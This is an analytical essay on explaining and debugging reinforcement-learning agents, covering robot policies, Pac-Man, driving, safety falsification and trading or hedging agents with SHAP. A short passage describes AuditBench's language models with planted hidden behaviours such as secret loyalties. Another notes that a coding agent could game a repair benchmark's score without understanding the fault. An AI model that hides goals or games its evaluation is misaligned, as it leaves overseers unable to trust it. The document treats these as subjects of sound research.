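Researchers have begun to look inside robot policies that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. It is harder to know which concepts to probe for in these policies than in Sokoban, so *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels. The autoencoder learns to convert each list of activations into a longer list that is almost all zeros, and to rebuild the original from it. Ideally, each number in the longer list, called a feature,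 corresponds to one thing, such as what the gripper is doing. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also applies sparse autoencoders to these policies, and cites earlier attempts to steer robots by changing the features. A person or another program still has to work out what each feature means. A feature that predicts a failure also may not cause it, so the objection to relying on probes alone applies here too.

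AI systems may reduce the expert work needed to find such plans. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of six AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. Du and Chung, one of whom had worked on the original 2025 study, divided that study's findings into 11 parts. The team, which had no internet access, rediscovered an average of 75.8% of them over three runs. The question itself was a large hint, and the language models may have encountered the 2025 study in training. But other research systems built on the same models found only 6% to 19% of the findings, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result.

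The AI agents were good at finding concepts to probe, but they missed that the Sokoban agent's plans grow from both ends. For now, they are least reliable at using such concepts to change an agent's behaviour, which is needed to show that a network uses the plan a probe has found.

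## Using explanations to find and repair faults in agents

The researchers who studied the Sokoban agent used their account of how it plans to predict that it would do worse in long corridors, and it did. A tester can use almost any explanation this way, by writing down the rule the agent seems to follow, working out where the rule should hold and where following it would be dangerous, and running the agent in those cases.

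An explanation can help find faults even if it is wrong, as long as someone tests it. For example, someone who watches a few dry crossings of the six-cell strip might conclude that the robot always goes right. If so, it should also go right on a wet floor, which would be dangerous in cell 3. A tester can check this with a single run that starts in cell 3 with the floor wet. If the robot slides into the pit, the tester has found a fault. If it turns left, the explanation was wrong, and the tester now knows a condition it left out.

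### How many runs an explanation can save

If an agent fails in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that number must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If an agent fails in 1 of 10,000 episodes, a tester needs 29,956 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If an explanation points to a region where 1 run in 100 fails, the tester needs only 299 runs in that region for the same chance.

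The 1 in 100 is not the failure rate in use, because the tester chose where to look. The rate in use also depends on how often the agent gets into the region:

P(failure) = P(region) × P(failure in region) + P(elsewhere) × P(failure elsewhere)

If the region comes up in 1 of 100 episodes and the agent never fails elsewhere, the failure rate in ordinary operation is 1 in 10,000. If the region comes up in 1 of 5 episodes, the same test result implies a rate of 1 in 500. Targeted runs don't measure how often the region comes up, so the tester also needs a record of ordinary operation.

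The saving also depends on a simulator that can start an episode inside the region. If the tester has to wait for the region to come up by chance, and it does so in 1 episode out of 100, seeing it 300 times will take about 30,000 episodes, and the explanation will save only reviewing time.

If all 300 targeted runs pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate inside the region is below about 1 in 100, but has learned nothing about the failure rate outside it. If a wrong explanation sends the tester to a safe region, all 300 runs can pass while faults elsewhere go undetected, so it makes sense to keep part of the budget for random runs.

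### LEGIBLE: from learned rules to repairs

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, automate much of this procedure. Their method, LEGIBLE, has five steps:

1. Record 600 episodes and note which action the agent took in each state.
2. Score how much each feature matters to the agent's choices with LIME, a tool that makes many small changes to a state and fits a simple model to the agent's responses.
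3. Learn rules from the recordings, favouring the features that matter. A positive rule says when the agent takes an action, and a negative rule says when it avoids one. Discard any rule that is less than 90% accurate or applies less than 1% of the time.
4. Extend each rule to related situations, using a person's knowledge of the environment.
5. Run the agent again while enforcing the extended rules, and see whether it earns more.

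Step 4 uses metamorphic relations, an idea from software testing. A metamorphic relation specifies how a program's output should change when its input changes, without specifying the correct output. For example, a tester can require that a photograph of a cat keep its label after rotation, without having to fully define a cat. In Pac-Man, one learned rule was "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". Rotating the board by 90 degrees gives "don't go east if there is a wall to the east", and two more turns give the rules for south and west. In a driving simulator, the relations extend a rule about one nearby car to other cars, and a rule about the left lane to the right lane.

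In step 5, if the positive rules that apply all name the same action, the program takes it. Otherwise it sets the Q-value of every forbidden action to minus infinity and lets the agent pick the best of the rest. If the agent earns significantly more reward this way, it had learned to act well in one situation but not in related ones. Pac-Man agents had this weakness with walls. An agent that walks into a wall loses a point and stays where it is, and in two levels the agents earned more reward when the program stopped them from moving in any direction that had a wall and no food.

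Tappler and colleagues compared their extended rules with two random alternatives. One forced or blocked random actions in 3% of states. The other used random rules that resembled the learned ones in length and content but were generated without knowledge of the environment. The table gives the share of trials that revealed a weakness.

| Environments | Random actions | Random rules | Extended rules |
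|---|---|---|---|
| Six Pac-Man levels | 0–2% | 0–4% | 8–16% |
| Five driving tasks | 1–9% | 0–24% | 5–16% |

In Pac-Man, the extended rules were clearly better, but in three of the five driving tasks, random rules revealed more weaknesses. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not have suited those roads, which is plausible, since left and right aren't interchangeable if the reward favours one lane. On the basic highway task, the extended rules revealed a weakness in only 5% of trials. With a significance threshold of 5%, rules that made no difference could produce about that many by chance.

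For the repair, the program goes through the rule sets that revealed a weakness and keeps each one that raises the average reward further. It doesn't retrain the network, because the rules simply intervene while the agent runs. Tappler and colleagues compared the repaired agents with agents trained for twice as long:

| Task | Original agent | Twice the training | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, full-size level | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
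| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 |
| Highway-fast | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |

They report a largest gain of 273%, on highway-fast. The averages in the table work out to 303%, and the lower figure may be an average of the separate gains of the five agents they trained for the task. The rules beat the extra training on every task, so more practice alone does not explain the gains. But they report no comparison with a repair built from random rules, and on highway-fast random rules had revealed more weaknesses. Part of the gain may come from trying many interventions and keeping the ones that worked.

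LEGIBLE also uses average reward as its only measure. A rule that prevents one crash in 10,000 drives would make no visible difference in the 100 drives used to test it, so the method would discard it.

Enforcing rules worked poorly for agents trained with PPO, but the rules still helped with diagnosis. The PPO agents chased ghosts and often ran into dangerous ones. In the small level, ghosts appeared in their rules about as often as in the DQN agents' rules (78% against 82%), but ghost vulnerability appeared far less often (21% against 60%). This suggests that the PPO agents largely ignored whether a ghost was vulnerable. One could test this by changing an agent's input while it chases a vulnerable ghost, so that the ghost is marked as dangerous, and checking whether the agent keeps chasing it.

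### A graph of the policy, a model checker and a search

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) looked for safety violations instead of lost reward. They tested their framework on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on insulin dosing for a simulated diabetes patient.

The framework starts by turning recorded runs into a graph. A program called CAPS groups similar states into clusters and labels each cluster with simple statements that the user supplies, such as "near the start". Arrows show the agent's actions and how often each action leads from one cluster to another. A separate network, the risk critic, estimates the future safety cost of an action, much as a Q-value estimates future reward. Clusters whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold count as unsafe.

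The model checker Storm then calculates whether the agent, as the graph describes it, has at least the required probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe cluster. If not, Storm returns a path that a developer can read. In Navigation2, one such path went north-east from the start to a point left of a danger zone, then east into it.

If Storm finds nothing, the framework searches for failures that the graph may have missed. It runs the real policy from the states with the highest estimated risk. To check whether each state is familiar, it compares the outputs of five networks trained on the recorded data, since these outputs tend to differ on states unlike the data. It alters familiar states, moving towards states where the agent's Q-values fit badly with what happens next. It reports a violation when the risk critic's score passes a threshold.

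Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each environment. In 100 runs, the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. Like the 1 in 100 figure, these counts don't measure how often the agent would fail in use, because the search began in the riskiest states it could find and then altered them, possibly into states that the agent would never reach. A "violation" here is a high score from the critic, which may not mean a collision, so someone would have to replay each case to find out whether the agent really fails.

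### What the probabilistic guarantee covers

Le and colleagues sketch a proof that the probability that a safety violation exists and both Storm and the search miss it is at most δ. This bound applies to the detection method. It doesn't limit how often the agent fails or give the probability that an agent is safe when neither finds a violation.

Suppose δ is 5% and 96 of 100 agents are unsafe. The method could catch 91 of the unsafe agents and miss 5. Those 5 would pass along with the 4 safe agents, so 5 of the 9 agents that passed would be unsafe.

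The guarantee also rests on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a cluster marked as high-risk.
- The risk critic's error is below a fixed bound for every state and action.
- The five networks recognise unfamiliar states and actions, with a probability of failure of at most δ.

The last assumption already contains δ, so the theorem mostly restates a number that the developer has to establish separately. The other assumptions are demanding. The graph gave the same action as the policy in 83% of clusters in Navigation2, 51% in Maze and 37% in insulin dosing. In *xSRL*, an earlier method that put the same kind of risk estimates on the same kind of graph, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues could show only that the errors in those estimates stayed below 33.5%.

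The proof sketch also leaves out the number of runs. It assumes that the program will find the failure once it searches the right region. If the agent fails in 1 of 10,000 runs from a risky state, 100 runs from that state will miss the failure 99% of the time.

A violation in the graph doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe either, although Le and colleagues treat it as certain. A cluster contains many states, and a path may combine steps from different states into a route that the agent could never take. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann use a graph that includes every transition the policy can make and possibly some it can't, so if no path in the graph leads to an unsafe state, the policy can't reach one. When a path is a false alarm, their method refines the graph and checks again. The method requires a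 model of the environment, whereas Le and colleagues need only recorded runs and a simulator.

The last part of the framework repairs the agent by switching to a fallback policy when the critic's risk score for the agent's chosen action is too high. The fallback is trained to behave unlike an agent that seeks out danger. With it running, the search still found 63 violations in Maze and 57 in Navigation2, about a third fewer than before, while Storm's formal check found none in either. This is a strong reason to keep searching after a formal check finds no violations.

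The same critic guides the search, defines what counts as a violation and triggers the fallback. If the critic misses a danger, the search won't report it and the fallback won't prevent it. The shields that Rieder and colleagues explain with decision trees avoid this problem by calculating risk from a known model of the environment, but few real systems have such a model.

### Letting people ask for the evidence

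*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) lets users choose the tests by asking to see the agent in a particular kind of situation. An expert first defines true-or-false statements about a state, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The user then picks a start, an end and a constraint from menus, which allow 30,000 queries in the driving version. The system translates the query into temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until", and retrieves matching clips from a library of recorded runs.

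People without training in logic could use the menus. In a study with 40 participants, about 90% answered correctly on four of six questions that asked them to match queries with clips or descriptions.

A smaller study tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find faults. As in the Space Invaders experiment, the researchers planted the fault. A car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then a second policy took over and tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students saw two clips of this and guessed the trigger. Eight then investigated with ASQ-IT, and five with 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips. An answer scored 3 if it named the exact trigger and nothing else.

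| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score, first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score, final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |

Three of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS group dropped the correct trigger in favour of a vaguer one. They couldn't request clips that would have shown which trigger was right, and one said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help "because I need to refute". One ASQ-IT user asked for clips of the car above another in lane 2, then above another in any lane, and then in lane 2 without the other condition. Testing the conditions separately, as an experimenter would, led the user to the right answer.

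With so few people, the difference in final answers could easily be due to chance. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large in favour of ASQ-IT would arise about 32% of the time. The fault also suited ASQ-IT, because users could select both parts of the trigger from the menus. The menus had no option for the car's speed, which participants in the earlier study had asked to control, so a trigger that depended on speed would have been much harder to find.

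ASQ-IT's library contains only recorded runs, so a query about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes will probably return nothing unless the library is enormous. A user could wrongly take the empty result as evidence that the agent doesn't fail in that way. ASQ-IT would work better for such failures if it could start new simulations in the situation the user describes.

### Do explanation tools beat having no tool?

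A developer with a broken agent also needs to know whether an explanation tool is worth using, and some of the evidence that Rachum and colleagues collect is discouraging. In ALMANACS (2023), Mills and colleagues had a language model use explanations to predict another model's behaviour, and no explanation method led to better predictions than providing no explanation. In Pando (2026), Zhong and colleagues found that most tools that examine a model's internals were no better at uncovering hidden behaviour than questioning the model on the same budget.

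*AuditBench* (2026) helps to explain such results. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questions a model and uses any available tools to predict its hidden behaviour. Some tools produced accurate hypotheses, but the investigator didn't necessarily use them well. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

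All three studies are about language models, so their findings may not apply to agents that steer cars or cool buildings. The nearest evidence from reinforcement learning is the Ms. Pac-Man study, in which saliency maps did no better than a one-sentence baseline. Ordinary debugging tools have also had mixed results. Rachum and colleagues cite one study in which coding agents fixed more bugs with a debugger, and another in which full records of a program's execution helped in only two of six combinations of data set and model.

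### EvalXRL: scoring explanations by repairs

In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark to make this comparison for reinforcement learning. They would plant a fault in an agent and ask a coding agent (a language model that can read and run code) to repair it with the help of one explanation method. The coding agent could use the method as often as its budget allowed, form and test a hypothesis, and retrain the broken agent. It would have no internet access and couldn't change the program that scores the result.

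The repair score compares the agent's performance P before and after the repair with that of an agent without the fault:

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. Suppose the broken agent earns 20, the clean one 100 and the repaired one 80. The score is (80 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.75. If the coding agent scores 0.60 without an explanation method, the method gets credit for only the additional 0.15.

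This no-explanation baseline is the lower control. In the upper control, called the cheat oracle, the coding agent gets a plain description of the fault. If it scores only 0.9, the missing 0.1 reflects the difficulty of the repair, since the agent did not have to diagnose the fault.

The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high, a cooling system trained on summer weather and used in winter, and a traffic controller that keeps switching its lights because this increases throughput per second, even though the queues grow. Several are cases of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.

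Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs significantly worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom rather than the cause. They presented a study design without results and left the pilot to a later paper, which does not seem to have appeared as of early December 2026.

The baseline may be very hard to beat, because the coding agent can read the training code. A capable one might notice a discount factor of 0.3 without any explanation of the trained agent's behaviour. Faults with no error in the code, such as the change of season, should be a better test.

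A high score also doesn't prove that the coding agent understood the fault. To repair the short-sighted robot, the coding agent could leave the discount at 0.3 and raise the large treasure's reward during training from 10 to 40. Going right from cell 1 would then be worth 0.3³ × 40 = 1.08, slightly more than the small treasure, so the robot would cross the strip and earn full marks. On a strip one cell longer, the value would fall to 0.32 and the robot would turn back. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method could raise the score by "short-circuiting understanding". Testing the repaired agents in a few environments they hadn't trained on would catch some of these cases.

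They also use the benchmark only for screening until they have compared the coding agent's verdicts with those of about a dozen programmers, because a picture that helps a person may not help a language model much, and vice versa.

Average reward is least informative about rare dangers. On the strip where the floor is wet in 1 of 100 episodes, the good policy earns an average of 9.91 per episode, without discounting, and "always go right" earns 9.85. Over 1,000 test episodes, the standard error of the average for "always go right" is about 0.05, nearly as large as the difference between the two policies. The benchmark score would therefore be weak evidence of whether the coding agent had fixed the fault, even though the unrepaired robot enters the pit in every wet episode.

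## Explaining the trades of portfolio agents

A coding agent in EvalXRL could retrain a faulty agent and run it in as many new episodes as the budget allowed. Someone testing a trading agent has less data, because markets have only one recorded history. Researchers mostly explain trading agents by attributing their trades to prices and other market data.

### Portfolio management as reinforcement learning

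At the start of each day, a portfolio agent observes a state, which may include recent prices, technical indicators (formulas that summarise past prices) and its current holdings. Its action is a list of weights w, which add up to 1 and give the share of its money to put into each asset. If y lists each asset's closing price divided by the previous day's, the portfolio's value is multiplied by w · y, and a common reward is ln(w · y).

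Suppose the agent puts 60% into a stock that rises 2% and 40% into one that falls 1%. The portfolio grows by a factor of 0.6 × 1.02 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 1.008, and the reward is the logarithm of that factor, about 0.008. These rewards add up over time to the logarithm of the portfolio's total growth. Many developers also subtract trading costs or a risk penalty from the reward.

Trading costs affect whether a portfolio agent has to plan ahead. Most backtests, which simulate trading on recorded prices, replay the same prices whatever the agent does. If trading is also free, today's portfolio weights don't affect tomorrow's opportunities, so the agent does best by maximising each day's expected reward separately. Unlike the robot on the strip, it never has to give up a reward now for a larger one later.

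### Dividing the credit among features

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide the result of a joint effort among the players. For an agent, the players are the input features, and the result is the difference between today's action and the average action. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out i, and v(C) is the expected action if the agent knows only the features in C. This amounts to revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each changes the expected action when its turn comes.

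Suppose an agent divides its money between a stock and cash based on two independent features. Each feature has two possible values and takes each one on half of all days.

| Share in the stock | Calm market | Volatile market |
|---|---|---|
| Rising price | 90% | 40% |
| Falling price | 50% | 20% |

The average share is 50%. Today the price is rising and the market is volatile, so the agent holds 40%. If it knew only that the price was rising, the expected share would be 65%, and if it knew only that the market was volatile, 30%. The Shapley values, in percentage points, are:

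- Rising price: ½ [(65 − 50) + (40 − 30)] = +12.5
- Volatile market: ½ [(30 − 50) + (40 − 65)] = −22.5

The features' credits add up to −10, the difference between 40 and 50. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that always distributes the whole difference, gives equal credit to features with equal effects, gives no credit to a feature with no effect, and gives each feature the sum of its credits from two games when those games are added together.

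The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so 20 features give more than a million. SHAP, a widely used software package, approximates the values. LIME, which LEGIBLE used to rank features, is a common alternative.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) argue in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that earlier work often left unclear what the Shapley values explained. Their framework, SVERL, separates three kinds of explanation. Explanations of behaviour address why the agent put, for example, 40% of the portfolio into a stock. Explanations of outcomes show how much each feature added to the expected return by influencing the agent's actions. Explanations of predictions show how much each feature contributed to an estimate of that return.

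In one example, a car follows a road sign and turns right, although the left route is equally short. The sign gets credit for the turn but none for the outcome. In another, an agent plays noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent and has to block a winning line. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. But every square gets zero credit for the prediction, because the predicted result is a draw in every position.

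SVERL explains an outcome by hiding features from the agent in one state only. In that state, the agent acts as it does on average across all states with the same visible features, and SVERL calculates the change in expected return.

SHAP values for a trading agent's actor network explain its behaviour, and those for its critic explain a prediction, but neither shows whether a feature helped to make money. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) comes closer. It attributes the portfolio weights to features, then uses the chain rule to carry those attributions through to measures of portfolio performance. SVERL's theory also covers continuous actions such as portfolio weights, but Beechey and colleagues give no worked example with continuous actions.

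### Comparing an agent with hindsight

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Guan and Liu, 2021) tried to explain why its trading agents performed well. One agent was trained with PPO and the other with A2C, using daily data on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from January 2009 to June 2020. The agents then traded for 295 days, until September 2021. Their inputs were four technical indicators for each stock and estimates of how the stocks moved together. For comparison, four standard machine-learning methods predicted returns, and an optimiser turned the predictions into portfolio weights.

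The explanation has four steps:

1. For each day, find the best portfolio given the returns that followed.
2. Fit a linear model of that portfolio's returns to the indicators. This gives four reference weights, one per indicator.
3. Calculate four weights for the agent with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the derivative of the Q-value as an indicator moves from zero to its actual value.
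4. Correlate the agent's four weights with the four reference weights, and average the result over all days.

Guan and Liu call this average "prediction power". For multi-step prediction, they replace each day's reference weights with an average over 20 days. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the annual return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility.

| Method | Sharpe ratio | Annual volatility | Correlation, 1 day | Correlation, 20 days |
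|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.11 | 14.7% | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| A2C | 2.04 | 14.9% | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| Support vector machine | 1.53 | 16.2% | 0.034 | −0.006 |
| Linear regression | 0.59 | 42.4% | 0.055 | −0.030 |
| Decision tree | 0.45 | 40.1% | 0.068 | −0.030 |
| Random forest | 0.36 | 41.2% | 0.052 | −0.015 |
| Dow Jones index | 2.00 | 14.1% | – | – |

They conclude that the agents traded better because of their stronger multi-step prediction. I don't think this follows.

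The correlations are tiny, and each daily one is calculated from only four pairs of numbers. If the numbers were unrelated and normally distributed, such a correlation would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. PPO's 0.090 is significantly above zero (z = 2.16), but successive 20-day averages share 19 days. The trading period contains only 14 non-overlapping windows, and if those were the only independent evidence, z would be about 0.5.

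The comparison's design also favours the agents, because their weights come from a Q-value, which already covers future days, while the other methods' weights come from a single day's portfolio. Guan and Liu ignore trading costs, so an agent in their setup has nothing to gain from looking 20 days ahead.

Diversification is a simpler explanation for the Sharpe ratios. The agents' volatility was close to the index's, while three of the four other methods had volatility above 40%, which suggests that those methods put most of their money in a few stocks. The agents' networks end in a softmax layer, so an agent that has learned very little spreads its money almost evenly. Comparing the agents with an equal-weight portfolio would have been a good test of this explanation, but Guan and Liu didn't include one. PPO's lead over the index, 2.11 against 2.00, is also too small to mean much over 14 months.

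### SHAP and LIME at trading time

In *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, De la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024) aimed to explain an agent's individual decisions while it trades, so that investors could check them against an investment policy. Their PPO agent divided its money among cash and five stocks: Apple, Visa, Alibaba, Adobe and Sony. Its inputs were the opening, high, low and closing prices of each stock, 20 numbers in all. They trained it on data from 2015 to 2017 and let it trade from 2017 to 2018.

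They used three techniques. A ranking of feature importance over the whole trading period put Apple's closing price first. SHAP split each day's weight for a stock into contributions from individual prices. LIME explained single decisions. It attributed a 21% weight for Apple mainly to Visa's high and Alibaba's closing price. For a 16% weight for Adobe, it showed that Visa's low and Alibaba's opening price raised the weight, while Apple's prices lowered it. An even split among six assets would give each 16.7%, so both explanations concern rather small departures from it.

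De la Rica Escudero and colleagues then imagine an investor who sees that Alibaba's opening price the day before raised Apple's weight in the portfolio. The investor remembers that good news about Alibaba lifted technology shares, and is reassured that the agent responds to such connections. But the agent saw only prices, and the investor added the explanation about the news. If Alibaba's price had lowered Apple's weight instead, the investor could have decided that money was moving from one company to the other.

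The paper reports no test of the explanations and leaves studies with real investors to future work. Nobody used an explanation to accept, reject or change a trade. The researchers could have tested the explanations without investors by changing only Alibaba's price to see whether Apple's weight moved as SHAP implied, or by retraining the agent from other random starting points to see whether Apple's closing price still ranked first.

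More recent studies give more detailed explanations. *SAMP-HDRL* (2025) maps SHAP values by asset and trading day, and separates an asset's average influence from how often that influence is large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) compares each factor's contribution to the portfolio with how well the factor performed, and presents the result as "engendering user trust", a claim that needs evidence from users.

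### Measuring fidelity and stability

In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues compare attribution methods without human participants. Four of their measures concern fidelity:

- **AIM:** replace the most important features with a reference value such as zero, and measure how often the agent still chooses the same action. Lower is better.
- **AUM:** do the same with the least important features. Higher is better.
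- **PGI:** add a little noise to the most important features and measure how much the output changes. Higher is better.
- **PGU:** add noise to the least important features. Lower is better.

A fifth metric, RIS, measures stability as the largest ratio of the relative change in the explanation to the relative change in the input, so lower values are better. The table gives some results for Lunar Lander.

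| Method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.26 | 4.90 | 2.65 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.99 | 4.32 | 2.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.93 | 4.38 | 2.80 |
| LIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.18 | 3.76 | 2.87 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.95 | 5.17 | 6.41 |

TabularSHAP, the team's own method, scores best when the fidelity test removes features, and LIME scores best when the test adds noise. A study that reports only one fidelity score can therefore change which method ranks first by its choice of test. TabularSHAP also explains the agent indirectly, through a set of decision trees trained to imitate it, so its explanations can be wrong where the trees and the agent's network differ.

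Xiong and colleagues also used SHAP to find a fault in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint*. Its bots kept attacking twice before using a special skill, although experts attack once. The SHAP values showed that the bots delayed the skill because the game had marked it as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a bug that failed to register the bot as standing on the ground, and fixed it. They could confirm the explanation by inspecting the game's code, but an investor has no similar way to look up why Alibaba's price should matter for Apple.

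All six of the benchmark's environments are games, and its measures would need care in finance. A closing price of zero is an input the agent has never received, and removing the closing price still leaves the opening price, which carries nearly the same information. Stability also doesn't guarantee quality, since a method that always gave the same explanation would get a perfect RIS score of 0.

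### Correlated indicators and changing markets

Suppose an agent holds 80% in a stock when one indicator signals "buy" and 20% when it signals "sell", each on half of all days. A second indicator, which the agent ignores, agrees with the first on 90% of days. Today both signal "buy". How much credit each indicator gets depends on how the program fills in a missing one:

| How to fill in a missing indicator | Indicator the agent uses | Indicator it ignores |
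|---|---|---|
| From days that match the known indicator | +18 points | +12 points |
| From all days, as if the two were independent | +30 points | 0 |

Using matching days gives credit to an indicator that the agent ignores, because knowing its value helps predict the action. Treating the indicators as independent avoids this, but it can create impossible inputs, such as a day when the high is below the low. SHAP usually treats features as independent. Beechey and colleagues prefer matching states, because an agent's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. Both methods are defensible, but a reader who doesn't know which one the program used can't tell whether the agent depends on the second indicator.

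The same problem affects the 2024 study, where the most important of the four daily prices varied from stock to stock. De la Rica Escudero and colleagues concluded that using all four was wise. But a stock's four daily prices are usually almost identical, so an explanation method may divide the credit among them more or less arbitrarily.

A change of market regime, such as a shift from calm to turbulent conditions, can change an explanation even when the policy and the trade stay the same. In the earlier example, half of all days were volatile, and the volatile market contributed −22.5 points to the 40% holding. If the record comes from a turbulent period in which 90% of days were volatile, the average share in the stock is only 34%, and the volatile market contributes −4.5 points to the same holding. A risk manager who saw the smaller contribution might wrongly conclude that the agent had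 become less cautious.

### An overfitted policy with a plausible explanation

A policy is overfitted if it has learned chance patterns in its training data that won't recur. Suppose a developer backtests 100 independent policies over five years, and none has any skill. The standard error of each annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√5, or 0.45. On average, the best of the 100 will be 2.5 standard errors above zero, a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1, which looks respectable.

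SHAP could describe that winning policy perfectly without revealing whether it is overfit. Shapley values show how a policy turns inputs into portfolio weights, but overfitting depends on whether the relationship between those inputs and later returns will last. Fidelity and stability scores don't measure whether it will last either.

*Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (Raj, 2025) nevertheless uses SHAP as evidence against overfitting. Its PPO agent relied mainly on interest-rate spreads and recent volatility, and less on short-term momentum, which Raj takes as a sign that it "avoided overfitting to noisy signals". But broad economic indicators change slowly, so a few decades of data contain few independent examples of what follows them. That can make them easier to overfit than momentum, even though they sound more sensible.

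The backtest is a much stronger warning. The agent's final value was about 1.1 trillion, compared with 43 for an equal-weight portfolio. If both started at 1, the agent would have needed to gain about 152% a year for 30 years. Raj acknowledges that his simulations may be optimistic, but still says the SHAP findings "improve trust in the learned strategy".

Sometimes an explanation contains a warning. In *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models*, Maree and Omlin (2022) trained five investment agents on market data from 1994 to 2022, then fitted surrogates that reproduced each agent's decisions from a small set of states. The most informative feature was the portfolio's maturity, which rose steadily from 0 in January 1994 to 1 in December 2021. Maturity therefore also identifies the date, so the agents may have learned which investments did well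 at particular times in the training data. Maree and Omlin instead compare the agents' reliance on maturity to the conventional advice to take less risk with age, and say it makes them more confident that the agents will cope with unseen markets.

But with only one market history, each maturity corresponds to a single date. An agent could use maturity to memorize which assets did well in which years, and the surrogate would faithfully copy those choices. Starting portfolios in different years could have separated maturity from date, because the same maturity would then occur in different markets.

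### A hedging agent tested in later years

The best financial study of an explanation concerns hedging rather than choosing a portfolio. A call option on a share index gives its owner the right to buy the index at a fixed price. The owner can offset most of the changes in the option's value by short-selling the index, which means selling borrowed units of it. The standard Black–Scholes formula gives the number of units to sell, called delta.

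Deep hedging trains a neural network to choose this number. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) argues that the original method counts as reinforcement learning, though some researchers doubt this because it has no value function. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, avoids the question by using TD3, an actor-critic algorithm. His agent hedged calls on the S&P 500, and its reward penalised only days with a loss. For each test year from 2015 to 2023, he trained the agent on data that ended two years earlier and used the year in between to choose which version to test.

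In every test year, the agent sold less of the index on average than Black–Scholes recommended, by between 0.009 and 0.052 units per option. This makes economic sense because investors usually expect more volatility when share prices fall. Higher expected volatility raises the value of options and offsets part of the loss on the call, so a smaller hedge is enough.

Zernikov also compressed each year's policy into a short formula. For 2016 it was

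delta = Black–Scholes delta + σ(eᵐ − 2.949)

where σ is the volatility implied by the option's price and m is the index's forward price divided by the option's fixed price. With m = 1 and σ = 0.2, the correction is −0.046, so the agent would sell about 0.45 units where Black–Scholes recommends 0.50. The formulas' choices had an average correlation of 0.995 with the agent's, but this is less impressive than it sounds, since the formulas start from the Black–Scholes delta and the agent stays close to it. Their average error was 0.021, compared with an average correction of only about 0.03.

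Unlike the other studies, this one included a test in which Zernikov let the formulas trade. They earned significantly more reward than Black–Scholes in six of the nine years, while the agent did so in five. Both did significantly worse than Black–Scholes in 2022, when the index fell by about 20% and rising volatility did little to offset the calls' losses. On days when the index and the call both fell, the agent's hedge recovered 92% of the average loss on the call, compared with about 101% for Black–Scholes. In 2023, volatility hardly responded to share prices, and the variance of the agent's final results was about 69% higher than with Black–Scholes; the formulas failed in the same way.

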